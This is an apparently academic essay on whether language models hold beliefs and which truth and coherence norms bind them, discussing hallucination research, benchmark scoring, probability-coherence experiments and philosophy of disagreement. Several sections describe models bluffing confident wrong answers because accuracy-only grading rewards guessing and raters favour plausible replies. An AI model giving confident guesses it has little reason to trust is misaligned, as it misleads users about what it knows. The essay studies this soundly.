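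A defender of the argument could say that the dog's attitudes are also supposed to be accurate, because evolution shaped them to be, whereas a model's states have no function at all. But training selects among possible settings of a network, and Goldstein and Levinstein hold that it can give internal states a function, as evolution does. A state whose function was to be accurate would be defective when it was false, just as the slow clock is, whether or not anyone assessed it.

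This reply faces a difficulty that also arises for animals. Evolution favours traits that help an animal survive, and these can include a tendency to react to false alarms. Suppose that a fox causes one rustle in twenty, and that being caught is a hundred times as bad for a rabbit as a wasted dash to its burrow. If a wasted dash counts as a harm of 1, the average harm is 5 from staying put (0.05 × 100) and 1 from running, so the rabbit should run every time. One could say that the rabbit believes a fox is there each time it runs, in which case evolution has favoured a belief that is false 19 times out of 20.

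The rabbit could also be described as correctly judging that a fox is unlikely, but running because the stakes are high. Which description is better depends on what else the rabbit's internal state does. If it only triggers running, it is more like a fire alarm than a belief. But if the same estimate affects how soon the rabbit comes out again and where it feeds tomorrow, exaggerating the danger will make those decisions worse. An accurate estimate, combined with a cautious rule for running, serves the rabbit better. So a process that rewards only usefulness can still produce states whose function is to be accurate, if many different decisions rely on them.

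The fact that training rewards something other than truth can't by itself settle whether models have beliefs. *Still no lie detector for language models*, which found that early truth probes failed, also rejects several recent arguments that models cannot have beliefs. Exactly what training rewards matters more, and this differs between training stages.

### What each stage of training rewards

In the first stage, the network estimates what comes next in a text and receives a penalty of −ln q, where q is the probability it gave to what actually came next. The penalty doesn't depend on whether the text is true. Suppose that, in a certain kind of text, 30% of passages say that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon and 70% say, correctly, that it isn't. A network that gives the false claim a probability of 0.3 has an average penalty of about 0.61. A network that gives the false claim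 a probability of 0.01 and the true one 0.99 has a higher average penalty, about 1.39, because it is penalized heavily on the 30% of passages that make the false claim.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) explain in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* why training the network only on true sentences would not fix this. ("Hallucination" is the usual name for a plausible falsehood that a model produces.) A model that answered "I don't know" to everything would never say anything false, but it would fail by the standard of this stage because it would be very bad at predicting text.

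Even a model that predicts well will make errors about facts that follow no pattern. A sentence that begins "She was born on" nearly always continues with a date. If the training text never mentioned this woman's birthday, the best the network can do is spread its probability over the whole year, and the date the program samples will be wrong about 364 times in 365. Kalai and colleagues prove that, apart from small corrections, a base model's error rate on arbitrary facts is at least the share of those facts that appear exactly once in its training text. If 20% of the birthday facts appear only once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

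Facts that appear only once in a sample matter because, by an idea of Alan Turing's, they can be used to estimate how much the sample missed. If a fifth of the facts in a large sample appear only once, about a fifth of the facts in the next batch of text will probably be missing from the sample. The limit assumes that the model is calibrated, which here means roughly that its probabilities match how often things occur in the text. The first stage of training pushes a model towards calibration, and therefore towards these errors. Models rarely get the capitals of countries wrong, because those facts appear again and again.

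Truth can still have a role inside the network, because accurate internal states often help a model predict text, as Goldstein and Levinstein point out. The first stage can thus make truth the standard for some of a model's internal states, even though the standard for the model's output is only whether someone might have written it.

Later, people compare the model's replies, and training favours the kind they prefer. A false reply loses only if the raters notice the error. If one reply gives the woman's birthday as 3 July and another admits to not knowing it, a rater who can't check may well prefer the date. The standard is whether a reply seems good to the raters. Good estimates of what is true and of what raters think would both help a model meet it, but where the two differ, the reward depends on what the raters think.

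There is some evidence that later training weakens the link between a model's probabilities and the truth. Kalai and colleagues reprint OpenAI figures showing that before reinforcement learning, which rewards or penalises whole answers, GPT-4's probabilities for multiple-choice options matched how often those options were right. Afterwards they matched less well. The comparison doesn't show which rewards caused the change.

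Developers also train models on problems whose answers a program can check, such as sums with known results and code that has to pass tests. An answer that fails the check gets no reward, however pleasant it sounds. This is the closest that training comes to the truth norm. The check is still imperfect, because code can pass every test and fail in use. Some benchmarks use a language model as the grader, and it may occasionally mark a bluff as correct.

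### Guessing is not believing

Even a perfect check rewards something a little different from true belief. Most tests give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model has a 10% chance of guessing a birthday correctly, guessing earns 0.1 points on average, while "I don't know" earns none. A model can therefore only gain by answering, however unsure it is. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined work this way. The tenth, WildBench, gives at most partial credit for "I don't know".

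*Why language models hallucinate* (2025), OpenAI's blog post about the paper, illustrates the effect by comparing two models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, got 24% of the questions right and 75% wrong, and declined to answer 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong, and declined to answer 52%. The usual scoring by accuracy ranks the older model higher, although it made nearly three times as many mistakes. A penalty of just 0.05 points for each wrong answer would put the newer model ahead. The accuracy ranking conflicts with OpenAI's published guidelines, under which a model should admit uncertainty rather than give confident information that may be wrong. Scores also affect training, because developers use them to choose between data, methods and models.

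Under the truth norm, a false belief is incorrect, but someone who suspends judgement has no belief that could be incorrect. William James pointed out in the nineteenth century that believing truths and avoiding errors are separate goals, and that a person can pursue one at the expense of the other. Right-or-wrong grading rewards only the first goal, because it gives no more credit for declining to answer than for answering wrongly.

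Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model about a penalty in advance. The instructions name a confidence level t, and a wrong answer then costs t/(1 − t) points, while a right one still earns 1 and "I don't know" earns 0. If the model's answer has a probability c of being right, its average score for answering is:

c − (1 − c) × t/(1 − t)

This is above zero exactly when c is greater than t. With t = 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25, which is 3 points. (The 2025 paper prints 2, evidently by mistake.) A model that is 80% likely to be right gains 0.2 points on average by answering (0.8 − 0.2 × 3). One that is 70% likely to be right loses 0.2 (0.7 − 0.3 × 3), and at 75% answering makes no difference on average. The 10% guess at the birthday, which raised the expected score under right-or-wrong grading, now lowers it by 2.6 points.

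The threshold determines only whether the model should answer. If t drops from 0.75 to 0.5, the penalty falls to 1 point and the model that is 70% sure should start to answer, but it should still be 70% sure. The rabbit's decision to run also combines an estimate with a rule for acting on it.

The two grading schemes still reward different estimates. Under right-or-wrong grading, a model only needs to identify the most likely answer. A model that gives the right date a probability of 12% and every other date less scores as well as one that gives it 99%. With a penalty for wrong answers, the model also needs to estimate how likely its best answer is to be right. Grading with a penalty therefore comes closer to giving the model credences that are supposed to be accurate, and not just a good ranking of guesses.

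*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), the peer-reviewed version of the paper, tested stated penalties for wrong answers on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, using the 4,326 questions of SimpleQA. The instructions expressed the penalties as partial credit for declining, which is equivalent but easier to understand. The models declined more questions as the stakes rose, so something like an estimate of their own reliability was affecting what they said, but the estimate was poor. With penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four models scored below zero and would have done better to answer "I don't know" every time. The result may not hold for everyday questions, since SimpleQA's are obscure, or for the newest systems, since all four models have successors.

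The researchers also tried a simple remedy, in which the model answers twice and declines if the two answers disagree. With no penalty mentioned in the prompt, this reduced Gemini 3 Pro's wrong answers from about 28% of the questions to 9%, but its right answers also fell, from 71% to 61%. A developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the remedy. Once the instructions stated how the test would treat errors, the remedy improved the scores of all four models at every penalty. (When errors cost nothing, the researchers had the model pick the better of its two answers instead of declining.)

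This makes the third premise of the argument against AI belief doubtful, at least if a state can be governed by the truth norm because its function is to be accurate. Training that checks a model's answers rewards it for accurate estimates of the world, and these would help it answer many different questions, as the rabbit's estimate of foxes helps it make many different decisions. But the same training can teach the model to state a date that it has little reason to think correct, so this reasoning applies to the model's estimates and not necessarily to what it says.

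### The charge of bullshit

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt used the word "bullshit" for speech that is indifferent to truth. A liar has to keep track of the truth in order to lead people away from it, while a bullshitter says whatever suits his purpose, true or not. The bullshitter need not be trying to deceive anyone about the facts. Frankfurt writes: "What he does necessarily attempt to deceive us about is his enterprise" (quoted in a Language Log post about the paper *ChatGPT is bullshit*, by Hicks, Humphries and Slater, 2024). For example, a student who pads out an essay on a book he hasn't read is pretending to report what he knows.

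Hicks, Humphries and Slater apply the word "bullshit" to chatbots. They call speech that is indifferent to truth hard bullshit if the speaker intends to mislead people about what the speaker is up to, and soft bullshit if not. They are sure that ChatGPT produces at least the soft kind, because either it has no intentions, and so doesn't intend to say what is true, or it has them, and its design suggests that it intends to be convincing rather than accurate. They are more tentative about hard bullshit. ChatGPT's function is to imitate a human speaker, and if that counts as an intention, ChatGPT intends to pass itself off as something with beliefs and an agenda of its own.

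The first half of the argument sets too low a bar for bullshit, since a stone also has no intention to tell the truth. Hicks, Humphries and Slater recognize this and add that ChatGPT, unlike a stone, produces text that looks like a series of claims. But so does the automatic announcer at a railway station, which has no intentions either. When it reports that a train is running late, nobody would call the report bullshit, because the system's function is to inform passengers and a false announcement would be a fault. A speaker without intentions can therefore still have a function that involves truth, and the question at issue is whether a chatbot has one.

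A model can fairly be called indifferent to truth if it has learned only to continue text, or to please raters who don't check facts. That description doesn't fit training on checked answers, where a convincing mistake gets no reward. Since developers combine these kinds of training, a chatbot's indifference to truth probably varies from one subject to another.

*When the Wrong AI Gets Called "Bullshit"* replies to Hicks, Humphries and Slater that their charge is a category error, because Frankfurt's concept applies only to agents who can know and believe things, and language models can't. This is a reasonable objection to calling a model a hard bullshitter. It has less force against the soft kind, which Hicks, Humphries and Slater define by what the speaker lacks. It also doesn't help anyone defend AI belief, since it clears the models of bullshitting by denying that they have any view of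 what is true.

The charge concerns speech, so even if it were right, it would not show that chatbots lack beliefs. The student with the padded essay still has beliefs, such as the belief that he hasn't read the book. Bluffing well may require something like a credence, because a student who bluffs in an exam picks the answer he thinks is most likely to earn a mark.

Frankfurt's term "bullshit" fits some answers much better than others. In May 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of them wrong, since his birthday is in the autumn. These answers didn't reflect any steady view about the date, and giving one implied knowledge that the model didn't have, which is close to what Frankfurt describes. "Bullshit" is the wrong word if the same model names Paris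 whenever someone asks for the capital of France, and plans journeys accordingly, because that answer depends on something the model got right.

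## Which consistency norms apply, and why

If a chatbot believes both that hot water can freeze faster than cold water and that it can't, we can tell without an experiment that at least one of its beliefs is false. Consistency is therefore easier to check than truth, and researchers have checked it in many language models. It is harder to explain why anyone ought to be consistent, and to determine whether language models ought to be.

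### Three norms

Philosophers call a requirement on how beliefs or credences fit together a coherence norm. The main ones are:

- Do not believe both p and not-p.
- Do not believe some premises while rejecting what plainly follows from them.
- Keep credences within the axioms of probability.

The norm against contradiction forbids believing something and also believing its opposite, but it doesn't specify which belief to give up. Suppose a woman believes that her train leaves from platform 2 and, having misheard an announcement, also believes that it doesn't. She has to drop at least one belief, and she could drop both and ask a guard. The similar-sounding rule "if you believe something, don't believe its opposite" would require her to drop each belief because of the other, even if one was a guess and the other came from the departure board. Philosophers say that the norm against contradiction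 has wide scope, because it applies to the combination of beliefs.

The norm about premises works the same way. If the woman believes that every train from platform 2 goes to Leeds, and that her train leaves from platform 2, she shouldn't deny that it goes to Leeds. The norm covers only what plainly follows from her beliefs, because nobody can see everything that follows from their beliefs. For example, the rules of chess determine whether White can force a win, but a player who knows the rules and guesses wrong isn't irrational.

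The norm also doesn't require her to believe every consequence of her beliefs. Gilbert Harman objected that such a requirement would clutter the mind with trivia, such as that her train goes either to Leeds or to the Moon. Still, Jonathan Way, reviewing Alex Worsnip's book *Fitting Things Together*, finds it hard to make sense of someone who has both premises in mind and isn't at all disposed to believe the conclusion.

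Under the axioms of probability, no credence is below 0, and whatever is bound to be true has a credence of 1. If two claims can't both be true, the credence that one or the other is true is the sum of the credences in each. It follows that credences in p and not-p add up to 1, that nobody should be more confident of a claim than of something it implies, and that two wordings of one claim should get the same credence.

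Each norm applies to a single believer, so Anna and Ben don't break any of them by disagreeing about hot water. Likewise, two opposite outputs from a chatbot break a norm only if they express beliefs that one believer holds at the same time.

### Whether anyone has a reason to be coherent

Kolodny (2005) argues in *Why be rational?* that people have no general reason to comply with the requirements of rationality. A blog post about his argument, also titled *Why Be Rational?* (2005), explains one of his objections, known as bootstrapping. Suppose a man wrongly thinks he has conclusive reason to swallow a quack remedy. Rationality requires him to do what he thinks he has conclusive reason to do. If he had conclusive reason to be rational, he would therefore have conclusive reason to swallow the remedy, and his false belief would become true because he held it.

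The norm against contradiction seems to escape this objection because it has wide scope, so it never gives the woman at the station a reason to believe anything in particular about the platform. Kolodny replies that some rational requirements don't have wide scope, and that it is unclear in any case what reason people would have to comply with rational requirements. He suggests that the pressure people feel to be coherent comes from the reasons they think they have. The woman thinks the departure board shows that her train leaves from platform 2, and she sees that as a reason to reject the claim that it doesn't.

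Kiesewetter's *Review of Fitting Things Together* contrasts two conceptions of rationality. On the first, being rational means having mental states that cohere, which leaves open whether anyone has a reason to be rational. On the second, it means responding correctly to reasons. The second conception can explain what is wrong with contradictory beliefs without a separate norm of coherence. If a woman believes both that the train leaves from platform 2 and that it doesn't, any evidence that makes one belief likely to be true makes the other unlikely. At least one of her beliefs therefore lacks support, though the contradiction doesn't show which.

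Worsnip, in *What is (In)coherence?*, proposes that attitudes are incoherent if anyone who holds them together is disposed to give up at least one when they are fully transparent to her, and if this disposition is part of what it is to have those attitudes. The woman can believe both things about the platform while she is thinking about her luggage. If she were fully aware of both beliefs and felt no pressure to drop either, we would doubt that she really held them.

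On Worsnip's account, if a chatbot were shown its own "Yes" and "No" about hot water side by side and affirmed both, that would be evidence that it had never held both beliefs. If it withdrew one, it would be doing what a believer does, but a program that only searched its output for contradictions could do the same.

### The argument from accuracy

The most precise argument for the probability axioms assumes only that credences should be close to the truth. A perfect credence would be 1 for a true claim and 0 for a false one. We can measure how far someone falls short by summing the squared gaps between their credences and these ideal values.

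Suppose a forecaster has a credence of 0.7 that it will rain and 0.5 that it won't. If it rains, her error is (1 − 0.7)² + (0 − 0.5)², which is 0.34. If it stays dry, her error is 0.74. Credences of 0.6 and 0.4 would have brought her closer to the truth in either case:

| Credence in rain | Credence in no rain | Error if it rains | Error if it stays dry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.34 | 0.74 |
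| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.32 | 0.72 |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.18 | 0.98 |

She could have known this without checking whether it rained. The philosopher James Joyce proved in 1998 that for any credences that break the probability axioms, there are others that obey them and are more accurate whatever happens. Credences that already obey the axioms can't be improved on in this way. For example, someone who moves from credences of 0.6 in rain and 0.4 in no rain to 0.7 and 0.3 becomes more accurate if it rains and less accurate if it doesn't.

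The argument shows that the forecaster should change at least one of her credences, but not that she should settle on 0.6 and 0.4, because her evidence might support 0.9 and 0.1. Coherent credences can also be much less accurate than incoherent ones. Someone who assigns 0.1 to rain and 0.9 to no rain has an error of 1.62 if it rains, almost five times the forecaster's.

Squaring the gaps also matters. If the error were the sum of the unsquared gaps, the forecaster's total would be 0.8 if it rained and 1.2 if it didn't, the same as for credences of 0.6 and 0.4. Under that measure, no pair of credences beats another in both cases. Defenders of squaring can answer that the unsquared sum rewards exaggeration, because a forecaster who is 60% sure of rain would expect a lower error from claiming to be certain of it.

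Another argument uses bets. Suppose the forecaster would pay 70 cents for a ticket that returns $1 if it rains, and 50 cents for one that returns $1 if it doesn't. Buying both would cost her $1.20 and return only $1, whatever the weather. Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book. She could avoid the loss by refusing to bet, but software that acts on probabilities automatically can't refuse. For example, an insurer's system might hold back every claim with a probability of fraud above 0.5 and pay every claim with a probability of honesty above 0.5. If it gives a claim 0.7 for fraud and 0.6 for honesty, whether it pays depends on which probability it checks.

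### The author who expects mistakes

Suppose an author has checked and believes every statement in her book, but apologises in the preface for the mistakes that must remain. The philosopher David Makinson pointed out in 1965 that such an author's beliefs can't all be true, although she seems perfectly reasonable. If the book contains 300 statements, she is 99% sure of each, and errors in them are independent, her credence that all of them are true should be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%.

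The author's credences obey the probability axioms, so this preface paradox is a problem only for full belief. She could become consistent by giving up all 300 beliefs, but if she cares about the truth, that would leave her worse off, because she would probably lose about 297 true beliefs to get rid of three false ones.

We can accept her inconsistency without accepting contradictions. Credences in p and not-p add up to 1, so evidence can never make both more likely than not, but it can make each of 300 statements 99% likely. A sensible norm therefore forbids believing an explicit contradiction but tolerates a large body of well-supported beliefs that can't all be true.

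The norm about premises needs a limit too. The book's 300 statements together imply that it contains no mistakes, but the author is right to reject that conclusion. If two premises each have a probability of 99%, a conclusion that follows from both has a probability of at least 98%, so someone who believes the premises has good reason to believe it. With 300 such premises, the conclusion is no longer guaranteed to be probable.

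Language models are in the author's position to an even greater degree. If a model has learned millions of facts and also believes that it sometimes makes mistakes, as chatbots often warn, its beliefs can't all be true. It would be absurd to call the model irrational for that.

### From truthfulness to coherence

Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, ask whether coherence norms bind language models at all. A toaster has no beliefs to make consistent, so it is arational, which means that the norms don't apply to it. A person who believes a contradiction is irrational, because the norms do apply and she breaks them. Hofweber and colleagues argue that some models are like the toaster in this respect and others are like the person. They take for granted that models have internal states that represent the world, and their argument then has four premises:

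1. A state is a belief only if truth is its standard of correctness.
2. In a model trained only to predict text, the internal states have a different standard, which is how well they help with prediction.
3. Further training that rewards truthfulness can make truth the standard for some of these states.
4. Beliefs with this standard ought to be consistent, and credences with it ought to obey the probability axioms.

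They conclude that consistency norms don't generally bind base models but do bind models that developers have trained to be truthful. Truth matters here because states that are supposed to be true ought to be consistent, while other states needn't be. A man can daydream about being a head chef in Paris and a minute later about never having left Leeds. Neither daydream has to be true, so it doesn't matter that they can't both be.

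The first premise is the truth norm, which some philosophers reject. They could still expect a model to be consistent, for the practical reason that contradictory beliefs are a poor guide to action.

Hofweber and colleagues support the second premise by arguing that the text developers collect from the internet contradicts itself, so a model that captures it faithfully should do so too. People, they argue, learn from a world that contains no contradictions. But contradictory data doesn't require contradictory states. A historian who reads two chronicles that put a battle in different years can remember who wrote what without believing both. Similarly, a network that predicts text well has to keep track of whose text it is, because an author who has put the battle in 1066 rarely puts it in 1067 on the next page.

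A network might even build an accurate picture of the world to predict text. Hofweber and colleagues reply that this picture would still not consist of beliefs, since a simpler, false picture that predicted equally well would be just as correct by the standard of prediction. The second premise is the weakest of the four, because evolution also selects for something other than truth, and few people conclude that animals have no beliefs.

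For the third premise, Hofweber and colleagues describe several ways in which a model's states could acquire truth as their standard. People can reward truthful answers, a camera can connect the model to its surroundings, or developers can train it on text they chose because it was true. In the last case, text that merely happens to be true isn't enough. They admit that human raters reward what they believe to be true, so the premise is more plausible when a program checks the answers. This also suggests that the norms may bind a model when it does arithmetic but not when it comments on a user's poems.

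The preface paradox shows that the fourth premise needs a limit. Hofweber and colleagues argue that inconsistent beliefs conflict with the standard of truth, since they can't all be true. But an author can reasonably believe each claim in a book and also believe that the book contains an error, and those beliefs can't all be true either. The standard of truth does support a norm against explicit contradictions and, through Joyce's proof, the probability axioms.

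If these premises hold, the norms apply regardless of how a model acquired its beliefs. For example, developers might edit a model so that it believes the Eiffel Tower is in Rome. This change is neither rational nor irrational, because the model didn't respond to a reason. But the model now has to give up either the new belief or its belief that the tower is in Paris. Hofweber and colleagues don't extend this to norms for updating on evidence, because they think nothing counts as evidence for current models, though a document that a user pastes into the conversation seems like a plausible example.

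They also point out that a model could have two conflicting aims. Its first training rewards matching incoherent text and its later training rewards truthfulness, so an inconsistent pair of answers might meet the first aim while failing the second. To separate the two, Peter Hase and the same colleagues trained a new model on text with a known amount of incoherence, and the model's probabilities tracked that amount. Hofweber and colleagues take this largely as a sign that the norms have some effect, but it could equally show that the model was reproducing its training text.

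### A credence from "yes" and "no"

The probability axioms can bind a model only if it has credences. Hofweber and colleagues propose to calculate them from the probabilities of the model's next words, using a definition they call the Minimal Assent Connection:

cr(p) = as(p) / [as(p) + ds(p)]

Here as(p) is the total probability of all replies that agree when the prompt is "Is it the case that p?", and ds(p) is the total for replies that disagree. In the earlier example about hot water, this ratio came to about 0.7. The calculation excludes refusals. It also excludes replies such as "I'm quite sure", because Hofweber and colleagues want to be able to ask separately whether the confidence a model expresses matches its credence.

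Keeling and Street considered the same ratio and found no justification for it. Hofweber and colleagues defend it mainly by saying that it is natural to connect a higher probability of "yes" with a stronger belief. They accept that the method captures only what a model reveals in its answers, so it would fail with a model that lies. The definition rightly doesn't force the credences in p and not-p to add up to 1. If it did, no model could break the norm.

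A later experiment challenges this definition. In *Beyond Calibration*, Li, He and Li (2026) used 160 short texts, each of which fit exactly one of three labels. In 100 of them, for instance, a second sentence either followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. They asked the model Qwen3.8-27B whether each label applied and, separately, whether it did not apply, which gave 480 pairs of questions. They obtained the probabilities in two ways. First, they divided the probability of "yes" as the next word by the total for "yes" and "no", which is nearly the same as a shortcut that Hofweber and colleagues recommend. Second, they asked the model to write down its probabilities.

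The probabilities of a statement and its negation should add up to 1. Their sums were off by an average of 0.293 with the next-word method and 0.122 with the written method. The next-word sums were usually too low, by 0.264 on average, while the written sums were too high by 0.054 on average. In 196 of the 480 pairs, the model rejected both the statement and its negation under the next-word method.

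Because the two methods err in opposite directions, either one of them mismeasures the model's credences or the model has no single set of credences. This is strong evidence against treating the next-word ratio as a model's credence by definition. The case for written probabilities is stronger, because Smolin and Wilder found that they predict the decisions of capable models. Li and his co-authors switched off the model's reasoning, and they cite a study in which GPT-5 gave a claim and its negation probabilities that added up to almost exactly 1. Their results are therefore weak evidence about the most capable systems.

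The researchers mainly studied Jev, a system from the company TypeSafe that answers questions with a probability instead of text. It missed by only 0.064 on the same pairs. Random variation between identical requests would account for about 0.013 of that, so most of the error was real. When the researchers asked about the three labels one at a time, Jev's probabilities added up to 1.14 on average, and to more than 1 for 159 of the 160 texts.

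The accuracy argument implies that one could improve such an answer without reading the text. If three probabilities add up to 1.14, subtracting about 0.047 from each brings them closer to the truth whichever label is right, as long as none falls below zero. When Jev instead received the three labels as options in a single question, the format guaranteed that its probabilities added up to 1. This made each answer coherent on its own, but Jev's probability for the same label still differed by 0.09 on average between the two formats.

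As Li and colleagues note, a system could pass all their checks by assigning probability 1/3 to every label and 2/3 to every negation, regardless of the text. Such a system would be perfectly coherent but have no view about any of the texts.

### In one dialogue and across several

Whether a model breaks the norms also depends on whether the questions come in one conversation. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, asked three models for the probabilities of future events. They gave each model 30 scenarios, ten for each of three rules: the probabilities of an event and its opposite should add up to 1, an event should be no more probable than one it implies, and two wordings of one event should get the same probability.

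In separate conversations, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a 50% chance that a Democrat would win the 2028 presidential election and a 55% chance that a non-Democrat would. It gave a 60% chance that Russia would control at least 70% of Donbass at the end of October 2026, and an 80% chance that it would control at least 75%. For almost every model and rule, more than half of the scenarios contained a violation. When the researchers asked the same questions within a single dialogue, Gemini's violation rate fell to 10%, and Gemma-4-31B broke a rule in only one of 30 scenarios.

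The rate across conversations probably exaggerates the incoherence. Filbry and his colleagues counted any deviation, however small, and the models' answers varied at random, so a model with a steady credence and slightly noisy reports would often fail. In one supposedly equivalent pair, the first question was whether courts would "block" restrictions on postal ballots, and the second was whether they would "strike down" the restrictions. A court can block a rule for a few months without striking it down, so it is reasonable to give the two different probabilities. The 20-point gap for Donbass is harder to justify.

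How much the result matters depends on whether the beliefs belong to each instance or to the model. If they belong to each instance, answers from separate conversations come from different believers, and Gemini's instances were mostly coherent. If they belong to the model, Gemini had incoherent credences about Donbass. Filbry and colleagues suggest that the models can apply the rules of probability but lack a lasting common representation to apply them to.

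The improvement within a dialogue resembles the disposition Worsnip describes, since the models became coherent once they could see their earlier answers. But a model that has just written 50% for a Democrat needs only subtraction to produce a matching answer for everyone else. Researchers could learn more by changing the earlier answer to 95%. A model that only makes its numbers add up would then give everyone else 5%, while a model with its own estimate would revise the 95% downward. Both would satisfy the norm, because it doesn't specify which of two conflicting credences to change.

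### Beliefs that have neighbours

A model can also answer a question the same way every time and still be easily swayed. In *Illusions of Confidence?*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) began with 995 questions that one version of the model Qwen3 had answered correctly 30 times out of 30. One question was which Brazilian was a vice-president of the International Mathematical Union in 2012 (Marcelo Viana). They then added distracting material to the prompts, such as a conversation in which other AI agents agreed on a different mathematician, Jacob Palis. Accuracy fell from 100% to 33.8%.

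They suspected that the answers which survived belonged to a network of related knowledge. To test this, they gave each of 2,000 facts about eight neighbours, such as other facts about Viana's career, and calculated this score:

score = f × (f₁ × f₂ × … × fₘ)^(1/m)

Here f is how often the model answers the main question correctly, and f₁ to fₘ are the corresponding rates for the m neighbouring questions. If a model always gets the main question right and gets four neighbours right 100%, 80%, 50% and 40% of the time, the score is the fourth root of 0.16, or about 0.63.

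Among questions that the models had always answered correctly, accuracy fell less on those with high scores. When the distraction came from other agents, Qwen3's accuracy fell by 17.6% on roughly the third of questions with the highest scores and by 28.8% on those with the lowest. For the version that reasons before answering, the falls were 11.3% and 22.6%. Two other models showed the same pattern. These results support the idea that a belief is more than a disposition to produce one sentence, since a model's knowledge of Viana's career helped predict whether it would keep its answer about him.

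However, the score measures correctness, and consistency only indirectly. A model with a consistent but wrong picture of Viana's career would score badly. Some of the lost answers may also have been reasonable changes of mind, because agreement among several agents is some evidence. But that doesn't justify the answers lost in a version of the test where the added material contained only true statements about the wrong person.

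### Consistency as a feature of the product

The publisher of an encyclopedia wants its entries to agree, and two entries that give different dates for the same battle are a fault in the book. The encyclopedia isn't irrational, because it doesn't believe either date. A company can likewise want its chatbot to be consistent, since customers dislike getting different answers to the same question. It can even want two different models to agree, although no coherence norm requires two believers to agree.

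The distinction affects what counts as a remedy. The company could store the chatbot's first answer to each question and show it to every later customer. Answers to identical questions would no longer conflict, but the chatbot would have no more beliefs than before. If its first answer about hot water happened to be wrong, every later customer would get the same wrong answer. A believer who discovers a contradiction, however, has to work out which of her beliefs is more likely to be true.

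Training for consistency lies between these cases. Xu and colleagues took 100 facts that Qwen-2.5-32B had got wrong and taught it the answers. They then trained a copy to give the same answers when related or irrelevant text came before the question. The copy answered 93% of the plain questions correctly. With distracting text added, it got about 61% right, compared with 31% and 33% for models trained by two more ordinary methods. The distractions in the test differed from the text used in training, so the copy had done more than memorize which answer goes with which prompt.

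But a belief should persist through irrelevant text and change in response to good evidence, and this method rewards only persistence. Xu and colleagues warn that someone could use it to protect false information against correction. If the premises of Hofweber and colleagues are correct, training that rewarded only consistency couldn't create beliefs, because a consistent set of falsehoods would earn the full reward.

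As with implanted claims, one could test whether the copy draws conclusions from the new fact, and then whether it changes its mind when shown a reliable record that contradicts the fact. If it did both, it would have acquired something close to a belief. If it could only repeat the name Marcelo Viana, the training would have achieved little more than the company's stored answers do.

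## When two answers amount to a disagreement

If Anna believes that hot water can freeze faster than cold and Ben believes that it can't, they disagree, but neither is inconsistent. If a chatbot answers "Yes" to a question in one conversation and "No" in another, and each conversation has its own believer, the two instances might disagree in the same way. The answers might also conflict only as two characters' lines in a play do. The difference matters to users because they have more reason to trust a view when well-informed parties agree on it than when they disagree.

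### Sentences, beliefs and arguments

"I am cold" and "I am not cold" conflict as sentences, but two people who say them to each other don't disagree, because each is talking about herself. People can also disagree without using conflicting sentences. *Relativism and Disagreement* (MacFarlane 2006) gives an example in which Mary thinks at noon that Socrates is sitting, and Peter denies at midnight that Socrates was sitting twelve hours earlier. Someone who searched a chatbot's transcripts only for a sentence and its negation would miss a pair like "The museum is closed today", written on Monday, and "The museum was open yesterday", written on Tuesday.

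Dugas (2018), in *Relativism, Faultlessness, and the Epistemology of Disagreement*, follows the philosophers Herman Cappelen and John Hawthorne in distinguishing being in disagreement, which is a state, from having a disagreement, which is an activity. Dugas may be in disagreement with Plato about government, but they can't have a disagreement because they can't interact. MacFarlane (2021), in *Baghramian and Coliva, Relativism*, points out that the state can continue after the activity stops. He has given up arguing with a neighbour about climate change, but they disagree as much as ever.

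Two parties can also argue without disagreeing. Two students in a debating club can argue about a motion on which they privately agree. Two copies of a language model can do the same if a program prompts one to defend the motion and the other to attack it, so a heated exchange between chatbots doesn't show that they disagree.

### Views that cannot both be accurate

In *Reply to Lasersohn, MacFarlane, and Richard*, Cappelen and Hawthorne (2010) favour a simple account: two people disagree about a proposition if one believes it and the other believes its negation. MacFarlane thinks this is not enough. Some philosophers hold that a single proposition, such as that Joe is sitting, can be true at two o'clock and false at three. If a woman accepts it at two and a man rejects it at three, they don't disagree, since Joe may have stood up in between.

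MacFarlane therefore adds the requirement that the acceptance and the rejection cannot both be accurate. An acceptance is accurate if the proposition is true in the situation that matters for assessing it, which here includes the time, and a rejection is accurate if the proposition is false in that situation. Even if Joe sat all afternoon, so that the woman was right and the man was wrong, they didn't disagree, because both could have been right.

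MacFarlane admits that even this condition counts too many cases as disagreement. Suppose Mary accepts at noon that the number of flies in the room is either odd or even, and Tom rejects this at midnight. Tom is wrong however many flies there are, so the two can't both be accurate, yet they are thinking about different times. MacFarlane keeps the condition as a working account because he has nothing better. Cappelen and Hawthorne reply that the simple account never needed repair, because it applies to what people believe now and doesn't imply that someone who believes a proposition disagrees with someone who used to reject it.

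Both accounts have the same result for most chatbot answers. If a chatbot tells a user in Leeds that it is raining and a user in Lisbon that it isn't, both answers can be accurate, and there is no disagreement. The answers about water can also both be accurate if they concern different conditions. If they concern the same conditions, they can't both be accurate, but they amount to a disagreement only if both express beliefs, held by different believers, such as two instances.

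When an actor on stage says that the Earth is flat, a woman in the audience can reject the claim without disagreeing with the actor, who may believe that the Earth is round. Likewise, a user can reject a line that a chatbot wrote for the character of a Victorian cook without disagreeing with the chatbot.

Propositions can also be incompatible when nobody disagrees. The number of stars in the Milky Way can't be both even and odd, but probably nobody believes either. If a teacher asks two pupils to guess, and one writes "even" and the other "odd", their answers conflict, but neither pupil has a view for the other to dispute. DeepSeek-V3's three incompatible dates for Kalai's birthday were probably like this, and it would be strange to call them a three-way disagreement.

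### Matters of taste

Suppose Abe says that liquorice is tasty and Ben says that it isn't. According to contextualists, each is talking about his own taste, so both can be accurate and they don't disagree. MacFarlane objects that Ben might well reply "Wrong!", which would be out of place if Abe had said only that he liked liquorice.

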